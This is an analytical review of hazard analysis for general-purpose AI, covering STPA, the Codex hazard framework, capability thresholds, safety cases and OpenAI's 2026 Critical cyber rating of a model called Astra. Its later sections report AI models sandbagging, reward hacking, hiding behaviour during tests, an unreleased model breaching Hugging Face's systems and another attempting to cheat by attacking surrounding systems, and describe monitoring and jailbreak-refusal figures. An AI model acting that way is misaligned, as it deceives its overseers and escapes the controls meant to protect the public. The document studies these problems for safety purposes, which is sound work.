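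Habli and colleagues use an intensive care unit to show how much detail a context can need. The unit's written procedure requires nurses to have a prescription before giving a drug by infusion. In an emergency, though, a doctor may tell them to start at once, before the prescription is written. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. Testing the model alone would be unlikely to reveal this hazard, because it comes from how the unit works in practice.

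Their best evidence that fixing a use first helps comes from a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. The researchers then changed the model's inputs and added a penalty to its training for dose changes above a set limit. The retrained model recommended large changes in 8% of cases, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. The researchers could write the penalty only because they knew which drug the model was dosing and what a dangerous change was.

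This was a specialised model, however, and the template is much less useful for general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues say that safety arguments for these are at an early stage and lack independent scrutiny, and they call for case studies.

### Harms that do not depend on the use

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its setting. He objected to blanket statements that rule out either.

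The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They agree that developers should train models to refuse requests for such images. They also limit their argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents. They think it makes sense to study the models when the concern is people relying too much on flawed medical or legal advice, and they cite an investigation that found high rates of wrong answers about an election. The pharmacy's chatbot is closer to this case than to phishing.

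It can be hard to tell which harms are independent of context. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, then withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject has consented. They still think that refusing to make any nude images is a reasonable trade-off for many developers, since society loses less from that than from a model that will not write emails. But judging that trade-off means comparing a capability's good and bad uses across all settings, which is already a kind of analysis of the model.

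Habli and colleagues make the more damaging concession that some abilities are worrying in any context, such as hiding behaviour during testing or undermining human oversight. They prefer not to call these abilities safe or unsafe, but say developers should ensure with high confidence that a model does not exhibit them. That distinction seems weak, because if a hazard is a potential source of harm, as the ISO/IEC guide has it, a tendency to deceive testers is a hazard before anybody chooses a use. Such a tendency would also undermine the assessments of individual uses, since the hospital and the pharmacy both rely on tests to learn how the model behaves. O'Keefe is therefore right that a blanket rule against analysing models goes too far, although most of the hazards in the hospital and pharmacy example still could not be identified without a use.

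### Whether a model without a standard is unsafe

Some supporters of the view go further and call a model unsafe if its developer releases it with no safety standard and no statement of what people can safely use it for. The metal rod example helps show why this is wrong. Suppose two cars have identical rods, but only one car was built where there is a standard for such rods. The rods are equally likely to snap, so the missing standard cannot be what makes a rod dangerous.

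The second car's builder lacks a good reason to trust the rod. Using it may well be reckless, even if it turns out to be strong enough. Meeting a standard does not settle the matter either, because a rod could meet a standard that ignored rust and later break. Somebody has to judge, partly by common sense, whether the standard is reasonable.

This objection leaves the practical advice unchanged, since a hospital should still not rely on a model that nobody has assessed for its purpose. But it changes the theory, because the model's hazards exist whether or not anybody has fixed a use. Fixing a use is one way, and perhaps the best way, to find those hazards and judge how serious they are, but the argument does not show that it is the only way.

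### Parts that engineers assess before knowing their use

The rod's manufacturer can also rate it without knowing which car it will go into. Engineers do the same with far more complicated parts. In the car industry, for example, a "safety element out of context" comes with assumptions about the vehicle, which the carmaker must then check.

Aviation has a similar arrangement, which weakens Khlaaf's comparison. The US aircraft regulations that Khlaaf cites also allow engines and propellers to be approved separately. An approved engine has stated ratings and operating limits, and the aircraft's manufacturer must install it within them. Regulators therefore certify parts that could go into more than one vehicle, even though they don't certify a generic vehicle.

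General-purpose operating systems are a closer match for language models, because their developers don't know what programs people will run on them. But an operating system does the same job for every program, such as keeping one program from overwriting another's memory. An engineer can say what a correct result is without knowing whether the program controls a syringe pump or a game. Nobody can say what a correct summary is without knowing who it is for, since a hospital doctor and a patient may need different things from the same notes.

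Even a simple part can be hard to assess in this way, as McDermid and colleagues found with their electric motor. The same fault can create different hazards in different layouts. If each rear wheel has its own motor, a motor that suddenly drags could pull the car to one side, whereas a single motor on the axle would slow both wheels.

Still, a model developer could borrow the method by assuming, for instance, that a qualified person checks every output against the source documents, and analysing the model on that basis. The hospital could reuse the analysis if its doctors did the checking, while the pharmacy would see at once that the assumption was false for its chatbot. This would still fix a use before the analysis began, but the developer would choose that use, before it had any customers. Customers could ignore the assumptions, however, and it is much harder to confirm that busy doctors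 check every output than to check the load on a rod.

### The costs of assessing every use

If carefully assessing one use took a person three months, assessing 1,000 uses would take 250 person-years, and a new version of the model could make much of that work out of date. These figures are invented, but McDermid and colleagues also think that safety analysis by hand is intractable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. They suggest building tools for the analysis, perhaps including general-purpose models that search for their own kinds of failure.

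The total is less alarming than it looks, because many organisations would share the work and most uses need less than three months of it. A tool that suggests titles for holiday photographs needs very little. Direct use is a harder problem, because when somebody at home asks a chatbot about a rash, no hospital or pharmacy is involved that could assess that use. McDermid and colleagues would make national AI regulators responsible for direct uses and leave specific systems to each industry's regulator, so a maritime agency would deal with voyage planning for ships. This division settles who is responsible, but the national regulator would still have to deal with the unlisted uses that made the model hard to analyse.

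Separate assessments can miss a fault that all the applications share. McDermid and colleagues warn that even different models are likely to have similar limitations if trained on the same data. They also worry about large failures across industries, such as every transport booking system failing in the same way at once. The regulator of a single industry has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to deal with such a failure.

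The hospital and the pharmacy could have this problem on a small scale. Suppose the hospital's analysts count on the pharmacy to catch any dangerous drug combination that a summary omits, while the pharmacy's analysts count on the summary to include it. If each system misses 1 dangerous combination in 200 and the misses are independent, both will miss 1 in 40,000. But if the model they share has learned something false about a drug, both systems will tend to miss the same combinations, and the joint rate could be as high as 1 in 200. Each assessment might look sound by itself, so somebody would have to examine the shared model to find the problem.

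Khlaaf's method gives no way to estimate how often a hazard will occur. Khlaaf says this is beyond the paper's scope and calls it an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The template has a place for frequency, and the skin-cancer example has a rating of "probable", but Khlaaf does not derive that rating.

A hospital could make its own estimate by having doctors compare a few thousand drafts with the original notes. The result would apply only to that model, those notes and those doctors, so the pharmacy would need a separate study. Until both studies were done, each organization would have a hazard with a severity of 1 and no frequency, and the index could not show which hazard needed attention first.

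## The view that analysis can start from losses

Some safety engineers start a hazard analysis from losses, the outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, and work back to the system that could cause them. They do this because people can agree on which losses to prevent without agreeing on what the language model is for. The hospital's discharge letters and the pharmacy's chatbot, for example, had different users, triggers and controls, but either could lead a patient to take the wrong drug and bleed badly.

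Starting from losses also helps analysts find shared faults that separate assessments tend to miss. An analyst who starts from the bleeding patient can trace the cause back through both the letter and the chatbot to the same model.

The best-known method of this kind is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that accidents in complex systems often happen even when no part has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a moving ferry do exactly that, so the device disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks. The device worked as its designers intended, so an analyst looking for deviations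 from its function would have found none.

### The four steps of STPA

The analysts first list the stakeholders, ask what each values and turn each value into a loss. Death and pollution are obvious losses, but a leak of sensitive information or damage to somebody's reputation can also count. The analysts then identify the hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A nuclear plant's release of radioactive material is a hazard, but wind blowing towards the nearest city is not, because the plant's designers cannot control it. Finally, the analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "aircraft must keep a minimum distance from each other".

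Leveson and Thomas call this step defining the purpose of the analysis, which is different from the purpose of the system. Analysts must say what they want to prevent, but they don't yet need an intended function with a definite value, such as 5 millilitres an hour. Leveson and Thomas even warn people trained in older methods not to describe hazards as deviations from a specified function, since the specification may itself be unsafe.

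The second step is to draw a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or software. It sends control actions to the process below it, receives feedback and makes decisions using a "process model", its representation of that process. For the syringe pump, a nurse sets the rate, the pump's software drives the motor, and a sensor feeds back the motor's speed.

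The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. For each control action, the analysts ask when it would be hazardous:

- to leave it out
- to provide it, or to provide it incorrectly
- to provide it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- to stop it too soon or continue it for too long.

The answer has to include a context, such as which drug is in the syringe. STPA analysts therefore need the same kind of information as a HAZOP team, but they need it two steps later.

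The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about and how a safe action could fail to take effect. For example, the nurse may be wrong about what is in the syringe, or the sensor may send no feedback. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, also lists flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes the method can uncover. Analysts use the scenarios to write safety requirements.

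The four steps of STPA do not require a physical machine. SAE's standard for the method, J3307, lists maintaining Google Maps as a possible application, with a virtual map as the controlled process. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at a lower cost. But they developed the method and refer readers to workshop presentations for the evidence, so the claim needs independent support.

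### Three machine-learning cases

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems that use machine learning and drew on the experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They have since revised the study.

The first system, a linear regression model at a Dutch hospital, predicts late-onset sepsis in premature babies before a doctor suspects it. The hospital was running it in the background for research, without using it for diagnosis. The lead author spoke to its developers but worked mainly from a published paper describing it. The analysis covered data preparation, model development and clinical use, and produced 33 unsafe control actions. One hazard was that the training data might include measurements that existed only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on those measurements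 could look accurate in tests but give very little early warning on the ward.

The control diagram for clinical use also depended on hospital policy. An alarm is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system in effect controls the doctors. An audit of the model's accuracy would give the same result in both cases.

The second system, still at the research stage in Canada, sets insulin doses for an artificial pancreas. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards which actions work best. The lead author met two researchers in the field over seven or eight months, monthly according to the main text and every two weeks according to the supplement. The analysis identified 17 unsafe control actions for the device in operation, all involving too much or too little insulin. For instance, a faulty glucose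 sensor could cause the algorithm to set the wrong dose. The diagram also had no direct route for the patient to correct the algorithm or the pump.

The third case is the closest to a general-purpose model. It concerned public demonstration versions of text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written prompt. The lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, drawing on artists and people involved in developing such models. The analysis had three parts:

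- Preparing the training data gave 22 unsafe control actions.
- Combining the model with filters for prompts and images gave 16.
- Use by a filmmaker to draw a storyboard, the series of pictures that shows a client how a video will look, gave 9.

Each part took 10 to 12 hours once the information had been gathered. Many of the problems were organisational, such as an overworked team delivering its filter requirements after the launch date. Others were less expected. For example, Rismani and colleagues suggest that filters built around English words could affect how language changes, a hazard they had not seen described.

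Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps but adapted their content. They widened the losses to include privacy, creativity and diversity. They drew system boundaries around the work of developing and using a model, because developers can choose data and filters but have little control over what the model learns. They allowed a component to be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, as with the sepsis alarm. They added loss scenarios in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do faster than anyone updates the safeguards.

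The study shows that analysts can apply STPA to quite different kinds of learned system. It is weaker evidence that they will find the hazards that matter most, because one person did most of the analysis and checked it against the literature and with experts. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's values affect the result and suggest that several people do the analysis separately and compare their lists.

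### From an unsafe control action to a requirement

The table uses one problem from the text-to-image case to show how far an analyst can get by starting from losses. The "responsible ML team" decides what the demonstration's filters should block. The last row is an illustration, because Rismani and colleagues' guideline doesn't cover safety requirements.

| Part of the analysis | Entry |
|---|---|
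| Controller | The responsible ML team |
| Control action | Set the threshold of the filter that checks finished images |
| Type | Not provided |
| Context | The demonstration is about to open, and its filter still has a setting chosen for another product |
| Hazard | The system generates an unsafe image |
| Losses | Diversity, accessibility, quality, reputation |
| Loss scenario | Nobody is sure who is responsible for the setting, and the product team gets no feedback from the filter |
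| Safety requirement | The demonstration must not open until a named person has set and tested the threshold for it. The product team must receive weekly counts of blocked images and of unsafe images that users report. |

A product team could act on this requirement without knowing what anybody will draw, but the named person still has to choose a threshold. For example, the demonstration might produce a million images a day, 1,000 of them unsafe. At the old setting, the filter misses 10% of the unsafe images (100 a day) and blocks 1% of the harmless ones (about 10,000). At a stricter setting, it misses 2% (20) and blocks 5% (about 50,000). The stricter setting blocks about 500 more harmless images for each additional unsafe image it stops.

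That may be a good tradeoff for a children's drawing website and a bad one for filmmakers planning a war film. The list of losses includes both creativity and reputation but doesn't give their relative weights. The analysts could find the problem and assign responsibility for it without considering a particular use, but they need to consider one to set the number.

### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

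OpenAI had already tried something similar on a language model. Codex was a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub, and programmers used it through the Copilot assistant or an API. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe how they looked for Codex's hazards. Khlaaf had left OpenAI by then, and a year later thought general-purpose models had too many applications for anyone to evaluate their risks.

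The team measured what Codex could do before looking for hazards, an order they admit may seem counter-intuitive. They did this because a conventional risk assessment relies on knowing what a system can do and how it fails, and nobody knew this well enough for large language models. They graded tasks by the reasoning a programmer would need. Codex handled relationships between two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It failed to write code in which several processes had to run at once and stay synchronised. It also could not write software from high-level requirements for a whole system, such as an aircraft.

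They then defined four losses, which they hoped would serve for all language models:

- **Direct harm** includes physical and psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, and violations of human rights.
- **Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation** covers output that leads people to harm themselves or others, or to join extremist groups.
- **Discriminatory harm** includes racist output and hidden bias in assessing loan or job applicants.
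- **Consequential error** means that people or institutions make a harmful mistake because of the output. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating doesn't count.

For the ratings, they used the scales that Khlaaf would later propose for AI in general, on which 1A is the worst rating and 4E (minor and improbable) the mildest. They rewrote the severity categories to fit the new losses. "Critical", for example, came to include discrimination or radicalisation that might put several people in hospital. They published three sample entries:

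| Hazard | Rating before controls | Examples of controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps somebody build a weapon or another safety-critical system | 1E | Limits on the rate of requests | 3E |
| Codex suggests biased code, such as code that assumes there are only two genders | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, better training data | 2C |
| Codex adds further defects to code that already contains a bug | 2B | Security analysis tools, documentation of the model's limits | 2C |

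Under the team's rules, 2B means "stop operations and rectify immediately", while 2C means senior management decides whether to accept the risk. The everyday hazards of bias and bugs therefore started with a more urgent rating than the weapon, because Codex was too limited to help much with building one. The weapon's second rating is odd because it changes the severity from 1 to 3. A limit on requests might make a weapon harder to build, but a finished weapon would be just as deadly.

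The other main risks included insecure code, lost jobs, unclear legal liability for copied code, and programmers who trust the model so much that they stop checking its work. Khlaaf and colleagues had too little data to put numbers on most probabilities, and did not know how far each control would reduce a risk. They published only the most pressing hazards and concentrated on the model's use for generating text and code, although people could also use it for tasks such as classification. They expected the risk from safety-critical uses to grow as models improved, so their "improbable" rating cannot be assumed to hold for a present-day coding model.

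The approach does not seem to have become normal practice in the following three years. In September 2025, Mylius reported in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that all the frontier AI companies had published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, but none described in detail a structured way to identify and analyse hazards. Mylius recommends using STPA to complement the thresholds and check what they cover.

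### Finding hazards and claiming safety

The same tradition also contains a strong argument against general-purpose AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) is a response to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of risks and safeguards by 96 experts. Dobbe, who also worked on the PHASE study, objects that the report treats safety largely as a matter of getting models to produce acceptable outputs reliably.

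Dobbe, following Leveson, argues that reliability is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. A facial recognition system could identify people perfectly for a government that persecutes them. A weather model can make mistakes without endangering a flight, because pilots get updated measurements and are trained for sudden changes. In both examples, safety depends on the people and rules around the model.

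Dobbe also applies Leveson's "curse of flexibility" to general-purpose models. The strength of materials limits what engineers can do with a bridge, whereas the main limit on software is how much complexity people can understand. According to Leveson, the worst problems arise when nobody understands what software should do, "or even what it should not do". A list of losses can help specify what a model should not do, since a developer can say that it should not help to kill anyone even if they can't say what it is for.

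But Dobbe concludes that nobody can claim a model is safe without a context of use, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe would prefer simpler models that engineers can analyse more easily.

This conclusion is compatible with starting from losses, because finding a hazard is easier than showing that a system is safe. An analyst needs only one plausible route from the model to a loss to find a hazard, while a developer who claims safety must argue that no unacceptable route remains, including routes through uses that nobody has thought of. Dobbe gives developers good reason not to claim that a general-purpose model is safe, but no reason to delay looking for hazards.

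### What the analysts assumed about use

The sepsis and insulin cases do little to test the view, because each system performed a single medical task. The storyboarding case appears to count against it. Rismani and colleagues found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for deciding whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed it to producing and sharing one kind of output. This narrowing is close to Khlaaf's advice to choose one application first.

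The other two parts of the text-to-image case are better evidence for starting from losses. They produced 38 of the 47 unsafe control actions, and neither required assuming that anybody was drawing a storyboard. They did require assuming that the model would be deployed as a public demonstration for creative work, with a product team, a responsible ML team and two filters. The Codex team likewise assumed that people would reach the model through an API or Copilot, and that it would mostly write code. The form of deployment is much easier to know than every use, and a developer normally knows it at release.

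Starting from losses isn't always enough, though. The analysis identified a missing statement of use as one cause of the hazards. In one of the loss scenarios for the training data, the product team fails to explain who will use the model and for what, so the responsible ML team falls back on generic guidelines, and its filters may remove images that matter to a minority culture.

The list of losses can also depend on an assumed use. Rismani and colleagues derived all six losses in the text-to-image case from the values of artists, engineers and responsible ML practitioners. None of the six is harm to a person shown in an image, although the study mentions sexual images made without consent among the problems it uncovered. In the integration analysis, the hazard of an unsafe image leads to losses such as those of quality and reputation. A victim of a fake nude would have started with a different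 loss, but analysts thinking about artists had no particular reason to consult such a person.

A developer could avoid some of this by starting from a broad standing list, like the four losses for Codex, which would count the victim's distress as direct harm. The PHASE guideline also recommends checking existing lists of harms from algorithms. But broad losses make it harder to know where to stop looking.

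### Whether the search can end

An analyst could connect almost any output of a language model to "direct harm". The definition of a hazard makes this problem worse because it assumes worst-case surroundings, which for a chatbot include a skilled criminal. A polite email about an urgent deadline would then be a hazard, since a criminal could use it for phishing.

Leveson and Thomas have a rule that prevents this kind of result for aircraft. "Aircraft in flight" is a state that could lead to a crash, but it is not a hazard, because an aircraft must fly to do its job. To apply the rule, the analyst has to know what the job is. For an aircraft, the analyst needs to know only that it must fly, not which route it will take. For a language model, "it must write what people ask for" would rule out treating every email as a hazard. It would not settle whether writing an email that imitates a bank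 is part of the job, since a company that trains staff to recognise phishing might ask for one.

The control structure limits the search more effectively than the losses do. The third step is finished when analysts have asked the four questions about every control action in the diagram. The diagram for combining the image model with its filters had six control actions, which makes 24 questions. A developer of a general-purpose model could draw a similar diagram of its own decisions about training data, filters, request limits, account monitoring and release. The developer could work through all of them before anyone had listed any uses.

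The result of the analysis would still depend on how the model is deployed. A developer that provides its model through an API can watch for unusual activity and close accounts. If it lets people download the model instead, it loses that feedback and most of its control over how the model is used. The losses would be the same, but the analysts would have to start again with a diagram that has far fewer controls and feedback paths.

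Outside the developer's organisation, each use has its own controllers, such as the hospital doctor who corrects a draft. Each part of the text-to-image case took 10 to 12 hours. At that rate, 1,000 uses would take 10,000 to 12,000 hours, or six to seven person-years, compared with 250 person-years at three months per use. But the 10 to 12 hours did not include the interviews and the workshop, and a less thorough analysis may find less.

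Language models could do some of this work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model and presents an STPA of the tool. The hazards identified in the STPA included an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while errors are unresolved. A tool like this might make it practical to analyse 1,000 uses, but a person or the tool would still have to identify those uses first.

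## The view that capabilities can be analysed before any use

Many AI safety researchers think that analysts can find a few severe hazards without a list of uses. If a model can break into well-defended computers, a criminal could use it to do so, whatever product it came in. The model might also do so unprompted if it escaped its developer's control. The developer can therefore ask what the model can do, and what protection that requires, before anybody has found a use for it. The largest AI companies now organise much of their safety work around these questions.

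### Harm before release

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, gave two reasons why advanced AI needs more than rules under which a developer builds a system, tests the finished product and then releases it or sends it back for more work. Such rules suit cars, since a faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road.

One reason is that tests of a finished system may not reveal how it will behave in use. In one of Korzekwa's examples, a researcher simulating evolution tested each mutant organism in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. In another, a simulated robot learned to put its hand between an object and the camera, so the people rating it thought it had grasped the object.

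The other reason is that an AI system could do harm during development by escaping the environment where its developer trains and tests it. In 2023, Korzekwa had to support this mostly with analogies, such as computer worms and a game-playing program that exploited a bug. The evidence is now stronger. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives the breach as one reason for changes to OpenAI's safety practices.

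A model in training has a context even though it has no customers. It runs on particular computers with particular network connections, and particular people watch it. An analyst can check whether those computers can reach the internet much more easily than predict what the public will ask a chatbot. Korzekwa's argument therefore shows that analysts should start with the developer's own facilities, which product rules tend to leave out, not that they can do without a context.

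Korzekwa's doubt about testing also applies to the capability approach, which depends on tests too, but it is a less serious problem there because success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that writes a working attack has shown it can, whereas a model that fails may be incapable, badly prompted or holding back. OpenAI calls holding back "sandbagging", and its policy is to find a way of testing that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

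### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a dangerous field at which a developer commits to added safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For cybersecurity, the process runs as follows:

1. **Harm scenario.** OpenAI looks for a causal path from an ability to severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. One such path is that somebody uses the model to hack military or industrial systems.
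2. **Threshold.** OpenAI describes the ability that would open this path. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also reaches "Critical" if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.
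3. **Evaluation.** Testers measure the model's abilities during development and before release.
4. **Safeguard.** A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what would be good enough. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

A threshold gives analysts a definite value to compare the system with, as a design does in HAZOP. For biological weapons, the High level is meaningful help to a novice, compared with what that person could have done with the tools available in 2021. Testers can look for that without knowing what the model is for. But the value is an upper limit on danger, so it can't be used to check whether a discharge summary is correct.

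Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way. Its 2024 framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, and a revision in September 2025 added harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied sets of safeguards to "AI Safety Levels". In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports. It also dropped its promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The two companies therefore commit to different things when a threshold is reached.

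Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Under it, developers write scenarios for each serious risk, define risk tiers by what a model can do, evaluate the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation.

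### OpenAI's decision on Astra

GPT-6 Astra went through these steps in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. This was a sensible response to lopsided evidence, because waiting for proof that the model had this ability would have left it under weaker controls while testers looked.

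OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the model.

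OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) placed Astra at the Critical level, the first model to reach it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

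The threshold covers "many" hardened critical systems, while the published evidence concerns browsers and an operating system. The inference is reasonable because those are difficult targets that many other systems rely on. But it required a judgement by someone at OpenAI, and another company could have waited for more examples.

The safeguards required more judgement. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating. It then judged the safeguards sufficient for release, but at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. The safeguards are meant to stop criminals from using the model for serious attacks, and to detect and contain the model if it acts without authority. The announcement gives no standard for judging whether they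 meet either aim. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 document, had already objected that it was unclear what level of assurance would suffice against misuse. It also described the Critical cyber threshold as sounding "extremely high". OpenAI rated a model Critical less than 17 months after publishing the framework.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a pass mark matters. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that a separate filter catches 99% of the remaining 8.5%, and that the two layers fail independently:

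0.085 × 0.01 = 0.00085

About 1 attempt in 1,200 would succeed. An attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have a 57% chance of at least one success. The filter's figure is invented. OpenAI also looks for suspicious accounts, which should stop many attackers long before their thousandth attempt. But if the filter tends to miss the same prompts as the model, attempts would succeed more often than 1 in 1,200.

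To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation and added tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The improvement is large, but OpenAI ran the tests itself in a simulation, and Korzekwa's model organisms also behaved well whenever they recognised a test.

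In November 2026, OpenAI gave the same Critical rating to a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla began releasing fixes. The model's dangerous ability is also its intended function. Under the threshold, that ability needed strong protection, which OpenAI provided largely by limiting access to a small group of vetted customers. Developers can analyse a model's capabilities before considering who will use it and for what, but they have to consider those questions when they choose safeguards.

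### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call conventional safety engineering "downstream", because it examines a system where people use it, and call the developers' work on capabilities "upstream". They wrote about the frameworks of 2024, but the comparison still holds in outline:

| | Downstream | Upstream |
|---|---|---|
| How analysts find risk | They trace the causes and effects of hazards in a particular setting | They measure abilities and consider the effect on society if nothing restrained them |
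| Where confidence comes from | Knowledge of how faults lead to failures | Tests of the finished model, followed by changes to it |
| Main controls | Backup parts, varied designs and highly reliable components | Further training, filters and monitoring |
| Main difficulty | Established methods cannot cope with general-purpose models | The tests say little about particular settings |

McDermid and colleagues don't count what developers call dangerous capabilities as hazards or failure modes. A model that can acquire computing power and run more copies of itself could use them to attack somebody, to search for signs of cancer or to make pictures of cats. Nobody can tell whether the ability is harmful without knowing the application. They prefer the aviation term "particular risk", which covers an event whose effects spread far beyond the part where it began. In their example, an engine bursts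 through its casing. The aircraft loses that engine's thrust, and the fragments can also cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines.

A model's ability alone would count as a hazard under the ISO/IEC guide's broad definition, so this disagreement is partly about words. Treating a hazard as a state of the whole system is more useful in practice. Being able to attack hardened computers is only an ability, but if a model with that ability has a route to the internet, the system is in a hazardous state that the developer can end by cutting the connection. Similarly, in the engine example, analysts assume the engine has burst and use the aircraft's layout to work out what the fragments could reach, without needing to know the aircraft's destination.

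For less dramatic problems, McDermid and colleagues propose "deviation classes", which are general ways a model can go wrong that developers could pass on to the analysts of each application. One is distributional shift, in which a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. Another is reward hacking, in which it finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The analyst then has to work out what specific failures each class could cause in a particular application. For example, if a car's model learned to drive in France and the car will be used in Germany, the analyst would ask whether German road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

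The hospital from the earlier example could use such a list when analysing the hazards of its discharge summaries. If the developer reported that the model became less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of notes, the hospital's analysts could ask what would happen on a children's ward, where the model might copy the wording of an adult dose. They would still have to understand the ward, but they would have a starting point for their analysis.

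McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, because it is unclear what a general-purpose model would be deviating from. This is less of a problem for some classes of deviation. Distributional shift is judged against the training data, reward hacking against the task that the developers set, and sandbagging against the model's own ability, so developers can look for all three without a declared use. An omission in a summary has no such reference point, because what counts as missing depends on the reader. Developers could therefore use deviation classes to pass some knowledge to the hospital, but these classes could not replace the hospital's own HAZOP.

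### Safety cases for general-purpose models

McDermid and colleagues sketch a four-part safety case with the same modules as the York template described earlier. The part for general-purpose models contains the developer's claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards, supported mainly by tests. If a hospital connects the model to a medical database to make its answers more accurate, the argument for doing so belongs in the part for models with a specific purpose. This division is sensible because the developer knows most about the model, while the hospital knows most about its wards.

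*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller sketch of what a developer might write. In its imaginary example, anyone with a free online account can use the model. The developer claims that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year. The developer argues "inability", meaning that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it does not cross certain red lines in tests. The developer leaves a margin for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and equip it with tools, and must write a new case when the margin runs out.

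Counting accidents could never support that claim. The developer would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe, by the same rule under which about 3,000 trials without a miss support a rate of 1 in 1,000 for the pedestrian detector. The safety case therefore depends on whether the red lines are in the right place and whether the tests would detect a model that had crossed them. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sound, even for near-term systems. The inability argument also no longer applies once a model becomes capable enough, as Astra did. The developer must then argue that the safeguards will work or that the model will not misuse its abilities.

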